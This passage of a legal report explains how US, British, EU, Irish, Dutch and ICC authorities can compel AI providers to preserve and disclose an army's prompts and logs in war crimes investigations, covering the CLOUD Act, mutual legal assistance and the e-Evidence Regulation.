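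The reach of a warrant that names no account also depends on how far back OpenAI is technically able to search for a prompt. Stanford CIS (2025) raised this question when writing about the Maine case, and OpenAI had not disclosed the answer. OpenAI's policy requires official demands to identify the account "unambiguously", so the company has grounds to resist a request that matches several users.

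### Microsoft Ireland and data stored abroad

In 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account data, which it stored in the United States, but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. Its US staff could have retrieved them, but the company argued that Congress had not authorised such warrants to apply abroad.

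The trial court disagreed and held Microsoft in contempt. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York reversed, relying on the presumption that US statutes apply only inside the country unless Congress provides otherwise. Several courts elsewhere reached the opposite result in cases about Google. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a Columbia Law Review article, points out that the two companies stored data differently. Microsoft kept a customer's emails in one region, while Google split data into pieces and moved them constantly between countries. A rule based on location would have made some of Google's data very hard for any government to obtain.

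The CLOUD Act became law on 23 March 2018, while the Microsoft case was pending before the Supreme Court. It requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (18 U.S.C. 2713). Prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot on 17 April.

Disputes are therefore now more likely to be about who controls the data than where it is stored. In the invented example, storing the recordings in the Dutch data centre would not protect them if the American parent could retrieve them. The parent might answer that only its Irish subsidiary can retrieve them. US courts decide such questions on the facts, including whether the parent has a legal right to the data or can obtain it in practice. OpenAI's European customers, for instance, contract with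 an Irish company, but that alone would not show who controls their prompts.

A provider can design a service so that the provider does not control the data. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* describes "data trusts", in which a company outside the United States runs the cloud as trustee and holds the means of access. Microsoft once sold a German cloud of this kind, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee. Encryption has a similar effect when only the customer holds the keys, because the CLOUD Act does not create a power to make providers decrypt data.

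The CLOUD Act leaves the requirements for a warrant unchanged, although people often claim that it gives the US government free access to anything an American company stores. A US court must have jurisdiction over the provider, which can include a European company with sufficient business in the United States but not one that operates only in Europe. US authorities must also be investigating a crime that US courts can try, unless they are acting on a foreign state's request for assistance. A judge must find probable cause before they can obtain content. The Act does not cover civil lawsuits or intelligence gathering. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, notably section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows them to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad.

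AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* states that, since the company began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. AWS has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers, and its figure does not cover non-content data or content stored inside the United States. Still, the figure suggests that such disclosures are rare for these customers.

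### Which atrocities can support a US warrant

A warrant normally requires a US offence, so American prosecutors can use these powers only for atrocities that are crimes under US law. Congress has criminalised genocide and many war crimes. It has not passed a general statute on crimes against humanity or aggression, although the separate offence of torture covers some of the same acts.

| Offence | When US courts can try acts committed abroad |
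|---|---|
| War crimes (18 U.S.C. 2441) | The offender or victim is a US national, a lawful permanent resident or a member of the US armed forces, or the offender is present in the United States |
| Genocide (18 U.S.C. 1091) | The offender is a US national, a lawful permanent resident, a stateless person who habitually lives in the United States, or anyone present there |
| Torture by officials (18 U.S.C. 2340A) | The offender is a US national or is present in the United States |

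In January 2023, Congress extended the War Crimes Act to cover offenders present in the United States. Before then, the Act applied only if the offender or victim was an American national or a member of the US armed forces. The Justice Department brought its first charges under the Act in December 2023, against four members of Russian or Russian-backed forces accused of torturing an American in Ukraine. The department used the torture statute against Michael Correa, a former member of a Gambian military unit who had moved to the United States. A jury in Denver convicted him in 2025.

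In the invented example, the officers and victims have no connection with the United States. If none of the officers ever travels there, American prosecutors will struggle to find a US offence to cite in the warrant application. They would have a stronger basis if one of the teacher's relatives were an American citizen. They could also investigate the provider's American staff for knowingly assisting a war crime, and a warrant in that case could cover the army's prompts.

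The warrant application could also fail because US law defines the crimes more narrowly than the Rome Statute does. The US War Crimes Act has no equivalent of the Rome Statute's rule on attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and its provisions on murder and serious injury exclude collateral damage. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that the officers meant to kill people they knew were civilians. Prompts might supply that evidence, but prosecutors must show probable cause before they can read them. They would therefore have to begin with witnesses, leaked documents or non-content data. The US genocide statute is also slightly narrower, since it requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in "substantial part".

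### Justice Department guidance on business customers

Armies usually buy AI services under business contracts. AWS reports that Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to seek a business customer's data from the business itself rather than its provider, "absent special circumstances". AWS also tries to redirect any demand it receives to the customer.

Asking the customer for the records works when the customer is a company whose employee is under suspicion and whose lawyers are willing to cooperate. It makes little sense when the customer is the army under investigation, because the army could delete the files as soon as it heard of the request. Prosecutors would have good reason to treat this as a special circumstance, send the provider a preservation request and seek a non-disclosure order along with the warrant. If the customer is a foreign state, they may also face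 a claim of state immunity.

According to AWS, since May 2023 prosecutors who know that the evidence is abroad have also needed approval from the department's Office of International Affairs before seeking an order for a provider in the United States to disclose it. The office considers the other country's laws and helps prosecutors choose between a direct order and a request to that country's government. For the recordings in the Netherlands, the office could advise asking the Dutch authorities, even though the CLOUD Act would allow a warrant to the American parent company.

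## How foreign prosecutors obtain records held by US companies

A foreign prosecutor who wants the prompts an army sent to a US AI company usually has to ask the US government to obtain them. The Stored Communications Act bars US providers from giving content directly to foreign authorities, and only Britain and Australia have agreements in force that lift this ban. Prosecutors elsewhere rely on mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case.

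The United States has about 60 bilateral treaties on mutual legal assistance, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, including one with Germany. A country without a treaty can use a letter rogatory, a request from its courts sent through diplomats.

### A German request, step by step

Suppose the federal prosecutor in Karlsruhe, who handles Germany's war crimes cases, is investigating the strike that killed the schoolteacher. The most urgent task is to stop the provider from deleting the prompts. Germany and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that also covers electronic evidence of other crimes. Its members run 24-hour contact points, through which German police can ask US authorities to send the provider a preservation request.

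If the provider received the request on 20 March, the protection would expire in mid-September even with a renewal, possibly before any court had ruled on the prompts. The Budapest Convention obliges the United States to preserve the data until it decides on the main request, so the prosecutor should ask American officials early how they plan to do so.

The prosecutor then drafts the main request. It needs to describe the strike, the offence under German law, the account, the relevant dates and the reasons for believing that the account holds evidence. It should also ask for a non-disclosure order. Germany's Federal Office of Justice in Bonn checks the request and sends it, with an English translation, to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs in Washington. Each treaty partner names a central authority to handle these requests, and this office is the American one.

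The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) describes how the Criminal Division handles these requests. A Cyber team handles those for electronic evidence. Its lawyers check each request against the treaty and US law, and often ask the requesting country for more facts. They then apply to a court in Washington or pass the case to federal prosecutors in Northern California, where many providers have their headquarters. An FBI agent swears to the facts in any warrant application.

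A federal judge decides whether to grant a foreign request for records and, under *18 USC 3512* (2021), may issue whatever orders are necessary to carry it out. The legal standards are the same as in an American case, so prompts require a warrant and detailed logs require a section 2703(d) order.

The FBI serves the warrant, and the provider sends its records to the FBI. Contractors then remove anything the warrant does not describe. The auditors found that this filtering can take a long time if the provider sends a lot of material or the contractors have to work in a foreign language. Calls intercepted from a whole town would probably involve both. The Office of International Affairs sends the remaining records to authorities in Bonn, who forward them to the prosecutor in Karlsruhe. Treaties often restrict the records' use to the case named in the request, so the prosecutor may need American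 consent to share them.

### How long it takes

A 2013 US report estimated that requests to the United States took about 10 months on average, according to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a brief by Matt Perault and Richard Salgado for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Both had worked on surveillance policy at technology companies. They add that countries often did not bother to ask for electronic records this way. Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference that year to criticise the United States for failing to answer on time.

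The 2021 audit covers the FBI's part of the process but gives no new average for the whole. Before the FBI set up a specialised unit in 2015, it took an average of 12 to 18 months to return results. From December 2016 to May 2020, it took about four months per item, and one request can contain several items. The earlier figure is longer than the supposed 10-month average for the whole process, perhaps because many requests never went to the FBI.

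The Office of International Affairs cut its pending incoming requests from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, but the number then generally rose. The office considered 120 to 150 cases per lawyer manageable, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on its two teams for incoming requests had more than 150. Between April 2018 and September 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost 79.

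### Why requests fail

Foreign prosecutors' most common difficulty is showing probable cause. Staff told the auditors that even some of their most sophisticated foreign partners usually had to supply more information at least once. Many countries could meet the standard for a section 2703(d) order but not for a warrant. Some foreign officials wrongly assumed that an American prosecutor could order a company to produce documents without going to court.

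The standard is especially hard for German war crimes prosecutors to meet because they often begin with a "structural" investigation of a whole conflict, as they did for Syria in 2011 and Ukraine in 2022. These investigations collect evidence before there is a suspect, so prosecutors may not yet be able to tie a particular account to a particular crime. They might do better to request the account's usage logs first. Heavy use in the hour before a strike, for example, could help justify a later warrant for the prompts.

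A request can also fail for lack of dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3512*, a judge can approve a search warrant only if the foreign crime would carry more than a year in prison in the United States. Most atrocities pass this test easily. The test is how American federal or state law would treat the conduct if it had happened in the United States, so a request that describes murder or torture can pass even though the US has no statute on crimes against humanity. The people involved also need no tie to the United States, so a German request could lead to a warrant for prompts that American prosecutors could not obtain in a case of their own.

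Records are harder to obtain when the charge is that officers launched an attack knowing the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. German law makes such an attack a war crime, but the US War Crimes Act has no equivalent, and an American judge might not regard deaths in an attack on a military target as murder. Requests about speech can also fail, because the US Constitution protects most public statements approving of war crimes, which Germany punishes in some circumstances.

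The Justice Department also decides whether to take a request to court, and treaties generally let it refuse on security grounds. If the army belongs to a close American ally, the German prosecutor has no practical way to force the department to act.

### What the British and Australian agreements allow

A CLOUD Act agreement lets a partner state's authorities send orders directly to American providers, without a US judge's approval. The British agreement dates from October 2019 and took effect on 3 October 2022 (Justice Department, *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*). The Australian agreement, which is very similar, dates from December 2021 and took effect at the end of January 2024 (Justice Department, *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia*).

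Both cover any private company that offers the public the ability "to process or store computer data", along with companies that process or store such data on its behalf. A hosted AI model fits this wording better than it fits the older definitions in the Stored Communications Act. The second part would also cover a cloud company that stores prompts for an AI company. A closed system for one defence ministry might fall outside both this definition and those in the Act.

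The agreements cover prompts, outputs and uploaded files as data that a company stores or processes "for a user". They also cover traffic data and subscriber information, including log-in times. They probably do not cover a provider's own business records, such as a sales manager's private note. British and Australian authorities can also tell a US provider to preserve data without going through American officials.

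The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state issuing the order. Britain's statute on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes allows sentences of up to 30 years, or life if the crime involves murder. The agreements do not require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a British prosecutor could use an order to investigate clearly excessive civilian harm.

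Orders sent to American providers may not intentionally target US citizens, permanent residents, companies, government bodies or anyone located in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner to get information about an American. In the invented example, the officers are foreigners abroad, so a British order could name their account. But the British agreement excludes accounts that a protected person also uses. If the unit shared one login and one of its analysts had dual US citizenship, the provider could object. The order must also identify a specific person, account, device or other identifier, which makes it hard to use a leaked prompt to search for an unknown account.

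The country that issues an order does most of the checking. In Britain, a judge can issue an overseas production order for stored data, and normally gives the provider seven days to comply. The Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, which the Justice Department (2022) names as Britain's reviewing body, must certify that the order complies with Britain's agreement with the United States. The Justice Department does not receive a copy of the order. A provider that objects must generally complain to the British unit first. It can then go to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which can rule that the agreement does not apply to the order.

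US law does not require a company to comply with even a valid order. Swire and Daskal explain that the agreement only removes the US ban on disclosure, and that any penalty for refusing comes from the requesting country's law.

When an order concerns a foreigner outside the issuing country, one clause requires the issuing state to notify the authorities of the country where that person is, which could alert the army. The issuing state can skip this if notice would impede the investigation, harm security or "imperil human rights". A British prosecutor would have a strong case for keeping the order secret from a government whose officers are under suspicion.

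The agreements also limit who can issue orders and how investigators can use the records. Britain may not issue an order on behalf of another government, so the German prosecutor cannot avoid the wait in Washington by asking Britain to issue one. The International Criminal Court cannot issue orders under these agreements either. Britain needs American consent before passing records to a third country or an international organisation, unless the data has already lawfully become public, as prompts read aloud by a prosecutor at a British trial might. Britain also needs American permission to use the data as prosecution evidence in a way that raises US concerns about free speech, and American prosecutors need British permission to use data in death penalty cases.

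### What Britain and Australia have used the agreements for

The best public figures come from a Justice Department report to Congress. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) summarises them for the agreement's first two years.

| Orders under the British agreement, October 2022 to October 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| British requests under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly wiretaps | 20,105 |
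| British overseas production orders for stored data | 37 |
| US requests to British providers, all but one for stored data | 63 |

Britain reported that the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms in the first half of 2024. It used the agreement almost entirely for live interception, which mutual legal assistance does not offer. War crimes prosecutors usually want stored records of past events, and Britain sent only 37 orders for stored data in two years. It kept sending mutual legal assistance requests at the same rate as before. The published figures do not show which crimes the 37 orders concerned, or whether any was an atrocity.

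Australia has used its agreement much less. Richard Salgado told a congressional committee in June 2025 that the agreement did not seem to be fully operational (*Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, 2025).

The British agreement also depends on politics in both countries. After reports in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to weaken its encryption, two members of Congress asked the US attorney general to reconsider the finding that British law adequately protects privacy (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The Justice Department had recently renewed the agreement based on that finding. Either country can end the agreement with a month's notice, but each may keep using data it already has.

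### The European Union and Canada

The European Commission and the Justice Department began formal talks in September 2019 (Wahl, *E-Evidence*, 2019) but still have no agreement. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), an Atlantic Council paper partly funded by Microsoft, draws on workshops with officials, companies and academics. Participants said the talks had made substantial progress before the US administration changed in 2025 but were now frozen. A ministerial meeting planned for late June 2026 disappeared from the EU presidency's calendar without explanation.

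The participants blamed politics more than technical problems, though one legal question remains. The CLOUD Act allows agreements with a "qualifying foreign government", and Swire and Daskal doubt that the EU as a whole counts as one. They suggest a framework agreement with the EU, under which each member state would make its own agreement. Congress would then have 180 days to block any agreement, so a German prosecutor could not use a new one for at least six months.

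The United States and Canada announced talks in 2022. Salgado told Congress in June 2025 that they were unfinished, and PolicyRisk lists them as continuing in 2026.

### What three newer treaties add

The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention, adopted in May 2023, is the only one of the three that deals specifically with core international crimes. It covers mutual legal assistance and extradition for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, with optional annexes for other crimes such as aggression. Its shared definitions should reduce disputes over dual criminality. States without a suitable treaty between them could also use it to request evidence. For example, once both countries had ratified it, Argentina or Senegal could ask Ireland for records held by a provider's Irish subsidiary.

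In August 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 40 signatories to the Ljubljana–The Hague Convention and one ratification, by Latvia. The convention takes effect about three months after the third ratification, so it is unlikely to be in force in December 2026. The Netherlands has applied its chapter on mutual legal assistance provisionally since February 2024. The United States and Britain have not signed, so the convention would not oblige the United States to help. Germany has reserved the right not to apply it to acts committed before it takes effect for Germany, which could exclude requests to Germany about current wars.

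The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, open for signature since May 2022, would speed up access to non-content data. Authorities could ask a provider in another member state directly for subscriber information, or send that state an order for subscriber or traffic data. The state should try to serve the order on the provider within 45 days, and the provider would then have 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data. Obtaining prompts would still require ordinary mutual legal assistance, although the protocol has a faster procedure when someone's life is in imminent danger. An investigator might try to use it while strikes were still going on.

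The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and it had not done so by 2025. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023. By 2025 the United States had signed but not ratified it. The Council of Europe's treaty office lists any later ratifications.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could eventually cover more countries than either of the others. Wilmshurst and colleagues distinguish the crimes it defines, such as hacking and online fraud, from the core international crimes. But its rules on sharing electronic evidence extend to any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and most war crimes would qualify. A prosecutor could use the convention to request records held in a state with which their own country has no treaty.

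More than 60 states signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN Convention against Corruption needed only 30 ratifications and still took two years to enter into force after opening for signature, so the cybercrime convention is very unlikely to be in force by December 2026.

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups object that "serious crime" depends on each country's own law. In some countries, criticising the government or having a same-sex relationship can lead to a sentence of four years or more, and a government could seek electronic evidence in such a case. They also argue that the convention leaves too many privacy safeguards to national law. CSIS's brief, written before states agreed the final text, described the draft as lacking basic protections.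 In atrocity cases, a government under investigation could charge exiled witnesses with a serious crime and ask other states for their messages.

Supporters answer that the convention forbids any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Iran tried to delete that clause during the negotiations, but most states voted to keep it. States can also refuse a request if they have substantial grounds to believe that its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnicity or sex, or if the conduct is not a crime under their own law. These safeguards could protect a witness whose messages are held in a country with independent courts and a government willing to refuse, but they would do little if that country shares the requesting government's aims.

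## European production orders and national powers in Ireland and the Netherlands

A German prosecutor can send an order for electronic evidence to an American provider's Irish subsidiary without going through the American or Irish authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has allowed this since 18 August 2026. But it does not allow such orders for data that a provider holds for a foreign army, so war crimes prosecutors will often need older national powers.

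### How European orders work

A European Production Order requires a provider in another member state to hand over data, and a European Preservation Order requires it to keep data. Both must concern a specific offence that has already taken place, so German prosecutors' "structural" investigations may be too general to support an order until they focus on a particular crime. Authorities may not issue these orders to help with another state's case, and the regulation does not provide for issuing them on behalf of the International Criminal Court. Suspects can also ask for an order, which could help an officer who wants logs showing that he rejected an AI model's ranking.

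The conditions depend on the type of data.

| Data | Who must issue or approve a production order | Offences | Notice to the provider's host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, and network addresses needed only to identify a user | A prosecutor or judge | Any crime | Not required |
| Traffic data, such as times and volumes of use, and content, such as prompts | A judge | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some cyber, terrorism and child abuse offences | Required, unless the crime took place in the issuing state and the user lives there |

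Core international crimes easily meet the three-year threshold. Genocide, for example, carries a life sentence in Germany. Even the German offence of negligently failing to supervise subordinates who commit such crimes qualifies, because its maximum sentence is exactly three years.

A provider that offers services in the EU must name an addressee for these orders, either one of its EU establishments or, if it has none, a legal representative. The addressee receives a certificate that lists the account, the dates and the criminal provisions, but not the reasons for the order. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that a provider may therefore be unable to spot legal or factual defects in the order.

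Suppose a militia, not an army, used the AI model to rank people, and a German judge sends an order for its prompts to the provider's Irish establishment on 1 October. The provider must preserve the prompts promptly. The Irish authorities receive the certificate and a summary of the case at the same time, and have 10 days to object. If they don't, the provider must send the prompts to Germany on 11 October. In an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, the provider has eight hours. The Irish authorities then have 96 hours to object, and if they do, the German authorities must delete the data or restrict its use. A prosecutor might use the emergency procedure if the militia were still using the model to choose targets.

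A preservation order lasts 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend it by 30. An order that reached the provider on 20 March would expire by 18 June. US preservation requests can last twice as long, but the European order continues for as long as necessary once the prosecutor confirms that a request for the data itself has gone out. Neither European order covers data that the provider stores after receiving the order, and neither obliges the provider to decrypt anything.

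The host state can refuse a production order on four grounds when it has received notice:

- Its law protects the data through an immunity, a privilege or rules on press freedom.
- Carrying out the order would clearly violate a fundamental right.
- The order would violate the ban on trying someone twice for the same offence.
- The conduct is not a crime under its own law.

The last ground does not apply to 32 listed categories of serious offence, including "crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court". A German order about an attack that caused clearly excessive civilian harm would therefore avoid the problem that arises with such a request in the United States.

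A provider can respond that it lawfully deleted the data before the order arrived. It can also object that disclosure would break the law of a non-EU country, in which case a court in the issuing state reviews the objection. If the provider ignores the order, the issuing authority can ask the host state to enforce it. Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

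### Whether a hosted AI model is covered

The regulation covers communications services, domain name and internet address services, and some other online services. An AI service would normally have to fall into the last group. It qualifies if it lets its users communicate with each other, or if it stores or processes data for them and storage is "a defining component" of the service. The British agreement with the United States has no such storage requirement.

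A conversation with an AI model is not a conversation between users. However, Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* explains that a messaging or comment function is enough to bring a service within scope, even if it is a secondary feature. Storage brings a service within scope only if it is central to that service. The table applies these tests to products an army or armed group might use.

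| Service | Is it covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Yes | The regulation's introduction names cloud hosting |
| AI workspace where colleagues comment on each other's chats | Probably | Users can communicate with each other |
| Chat service with saved conversations and files | Probably | Storage is arguably an essential part of the product |
| API whose provider keeps prompts for 30 days to detect abuse | Doubtful | The provider stores them for its own purposes |
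| API with zero data retention | Probably not | Storage is not part of the service, and there may be nothing to produce |
| Model rented through a cloud platform | Unclear | A court could treat the model as part of the cloud service or as a separate service |

Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, but that law has a different test, so the designation does not settle whether the e-Evidence Regulation covers ChatGPT. The Regulation does not provide for telling a company in advance that it is covered, so the company may find out only when an authority contacts it.

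The data must also relate to a service that the provider offers in the EU. A closed cloud that a company sells only to a ministry outside the EU falls outside the regulation, even if an Irish subsidiary runs it. The regulation is less clear about a militia outside the EU that buys a service European customers also use. The article could cover the militia's data, but the introduction refers to services offered "to the user in the Union", which suggests that data from users elsewhere may not be covered.

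A prosecutor with a leaked prompt but no account name faces a further difficulty, because an order must normally name a user or a unique identifier. The regulation makes an exception for orders whose only purpose is to identify the user, but it does not specify whether a provider must search its stored prompts to find that user.

### Why the customer normally comes first

EU data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An army that uploads intercepted calls to a rented AI model would normally be the controller of the recordings, and the provider would be its processor.

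Article 5(6) of the e-Evidence Regulation requires authorities to address a production order to the service provider acting as controller. Covington observes in *The EU e-evidence package is published in the Official Journal* (2023) that authorities will sometimes have to send an order to a cloud company's customer rather than to the company itself. This could work if the customer is a messaging company that rents storage, since it is also a service provider, but not if the customer is a militia.

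By exception, an authority may go directly to the processor if it cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller "might be detrimental to the investigation". The regulation's introduction gives the example of a controller who is a suspect. A prosecutor investigating the militia could rely on the second exception, but the order must confirm that it applies.

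The provider, as processor, must tell the controller, in this case the militia, that it has produced the data, unless the issuing authority asks it not to. The prosecutor should therefore ask for secrecy in the certificate and record the reasons in the case file.

The provider is probably itself the controller of some records, such as billing data and abuse-detection logs, because it decides why to keep them. An order for those records could go to the provider without relying on an exception.

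### Data held for a public authority

Article 5(8) sets a much stricter rule for data that a provider stores or processes as part of "infrastructure provided by a service provider to a public authority". An authority may issue a production order for such data only if the public authority is in the issuing state. Article 6 extends the rule to preservation orders.

| Customer | Can a German authority issue a European order for its data? |
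|---|---|
| The German army | Yes, if the provider's addressee is in another member state |
| The French army | No, only a French authority could |
| The army of a non-EU state | No, and neither could any other member state |
| A militia or private company | Yes, if the other conditions are met |

In the invented example, the army accused of killing the schoolteacher belongs to a non-EU state. A German judge therefore cannot order the Irish subsidiary to produce the army's prompts or even to preserve them. The rule has no exception for genocide, emergencies or a public authority that is itself under suspicion. Governments probably wanted to stop prosecutors in other member states from reading their files, but the wording also protects armies outside the EU.

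A prosecutor could argue that "public authority", which the regulation does not define, means only authorities of member states, since no others can be in an issuing state. But the article contains no such limit, so a judge would have to read one into it. The prosecutor might have a better argument if an officer used a personal subscription, because the provider would not have supplied that service to the army.

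Investigators could also seek the provider's own records, such as invoices and abuse-monitoring logs, which are usually in the provider's systems and not in infrastructure it supplies to the army. The regulation's preservation form lists copies of contracts and payment details as subscriber data, and lists purchase histories and hosting-service "tickets" as traffic data. If "tickets" includes support requests, an order might cover the army's complaint about mistaken identities. But a court could decide that these records are too closely tied to the army's account and apply Article 5(8) to them as well.

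The host state cannot refuse an order on the ground that it breaches Article 5(8). The provider can tell the issuing authority that the order breaks the rule, and the person whose data it covers can challenge it in the issuing state's courts. A mistaken order might still obtain the data, though the prosecutor would risk having the evidence excluded at trial.

Under the article, this rule depends on where the public authority is, so moving the recordings from the Netherlands to Germany would not help the German prosecutor. Matheson's *Ireland at the centre of the e-Evidence package* instead describes the rule as allowing only the state where the data is stored to issue an order in some cases. Providers should therefore read the article itself before relying on summaries.

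### Missing laws and early practice

The companion directive, which requires providers to name addressees, depends on national legislation. Most member states missed the 18 February 2026 deadline for passing that legislation. On 27 March the European Commission sent formal warnings to 22 of them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*. By August, 11 states had passed laws, six had published drafts and 10 had published nothing, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*. Germany and Ireland were among the 11, and the Netherlands had a draft.

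*The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, warns that a provider cannot ignore an order just because its host state has no implementing law, since the regulation applies directly. But the prosecutor may not know where to send the order. Salgado and colleagues wrote in June that, in an emergency, the prosecutor could send it to any other EU establishment of a provider that had not named an addressee. A July correction, published in Spanish as the European Union's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2023/1543*, removed that option. An authority can still use another establishment in an emergency if the named addressee does not respond in time.

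The Netherlands still relied on older procedures when the regulation took effect. De Clercq's *The EU e-Evidence package* reports that the Dutch electronic system for exchanging orders should be fully working in the first quarter of 2027, and that requests will go through existing legal assistance channels until then. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues* reports that in February Eurojust had already found problems with notifications, deadlines and differences between national systems.

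Official figures on the first orders are not due until 2027, when member states must send the Commission their data for 2026 by 31 March. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), which covers 2024, gives the best available indication of how prepared investigators were. Only 8% of the police officers surveyed were very familiar with the new rules, and 40% were not familiar with them. Google and Meta received 82% of the 303,289 data requests in the sample. AI companies may have much less experience of handling European requests, and police may have much less experience of sending requests to AI companies.

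### What Irish authorities can do

The regulation does not change member states' powers over providers on their own territory, and the rule on public authorities restricts only European orders. Irish authorities can therefore still seek a foreign army's data under Irish law, though state immunity or secrecy may stop them.

Many American providers have their European headquarters in Ireland. The country passed its implementing law on 15 July 2026 and set up an office to enforce European orders, under a Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation. Ireland told Europol and Eurojust that it expected large providers to name addressees there and to receive a considerable volume of orders.

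Irish police can open their own case only if Irish courts can try the offence. Ireland has universal jurisdiction over grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, but it can generally try other core crimes committed abroad only if the suspect is an Irish citizen. Police could also investigate the Irish subsidiary's staff for assisting a war crime.

Under Ireland's Criminal Justice (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1997, a District Court judge can issue a search warrant for evidence of an offence punishable by five years or more in prison. Police could use such a warrant to look for contracts and staff emails at the subsidiary's offices. The Criminal Justice Act 2011 also allows production orders, but mainly for financial crime and corruption, so it would seldom help in a war crimes case. Investigators should check whether the 2026 law, which also covers "other matters", has changed these powers.

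Irish authorities are more likely to act on another state's request. Under the Criminal Justice (Mutual Assistance) Act 2008, police can ask a judge for an order or warrant to obtain evidence for a foreign case. Ireland can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

In the schoolteacher case, the German prosecutor would have to send Ireland a formal request for mutual legal assistance, even though both countries are in the EU. The EU's faster procedure, the European Investigation Order, is unavailable because Ireland has not joined it, according to gov.ie's *FAQs*. If only the American parent can retrieve the recordings, the request might produce only the contract and support emails.

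### What Dutch authorities can do

The Netherlands has large data centres and a strong record of prosecuting war crimes. Its International Crimes Act of 2003 gives Dutch courts jurisdiction over core crimes committed abroad if the suspect is Dutch or is in the Netherlands, or if the victim is Dutch. In the invented example, Dutch prosecutors could open their own case if one of the teacher's relatives was a Dutch citizen or one of the officers travelled to Amsterdam.

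The Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure has several powers that could reach the army's recordings:

- Under Article 126nd, a prosecutor can order anyone likely to have access to specified stored data to hand it over. The offence must be serious enough for pre-trial detention, which usually means a maximum sentence of at least four years.
- Under Article 126ng, a prosecutor needs an investigating judge's approval to obtain stored messages and similar content from a communications provider.
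- Under Article 126ni, a prosecutor can order the preservation of data for up to 90 days and renew the order once.
- Under Article 125i, investigators can search premises to copy data stored there.

Article 126nd is useful for obtaining AI records because it is not limited to particular kinds of company, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that storage is a defining part of an AI service. But an order would achieve little if the Dutch company only runs the data centre building and cannot access customers' accounts. Searching the data centre might not help either, since investigators could find encrypted disks holding many customers' files. They would do better to find out first which company can retrieve the records.

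These powers will also remain important for European orders. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said that the regulation, the code and the planned implementing law would together govern how the Netherlands carries out the orders. The government plans to replace the code on 1 April 2029, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Elfde voortgangsrapportage wetgevingsprogramma nieuw Wetboek van Strafvordering* (2026), so its article numbers will probably change.

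### European Investigation Orders

The German prosecutor can issue a European Investigation Order without waiting for a Dutch case. Through such an order, one member state asks another to use its own powers to carry out an investigative measure, such as a search or a demand for data. Every EU country except Denmark and Ireland takes part. The 2014 directive that created the order has no equivalent of the e-Evidence Regulation's rule on public authorities, so Germany could use an order to seek the foreign army's recordings from the Dutch data centre. The officers and victims would need no tie to the Netherlands.

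Dutch authorities would normally have 30 days to decide whether to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out. They could refuse if carrying it out would harm essential Dutch security interests. They could not require that the conduct also be a crime in the Netherlands, because the directive exempts crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction if they carry at least three years in prison in the issuing state.

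European judges and prosecutors told Europol and Eurojust that such procedures were often too slow for electronic evidence. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could erase them before Dutch authorities accept the order. The German prosecutor should therefore ask the Netherlands for urgent preservation when sending the order. Dutch authorities should decide on that request within 24 hours where practicable.

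## How the International Criminal Court asks for records

The ICC's judges can order the production of documents, but the court has no police, so it depends on states to enforce its orders. The Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) cannot serve a warrant on an AI company itself, so it usually asks a member state to use its own powers. The OTP can ask Ireland or the Netherlands to do this, but the United States has never joined the court, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole court.

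### What member states must do

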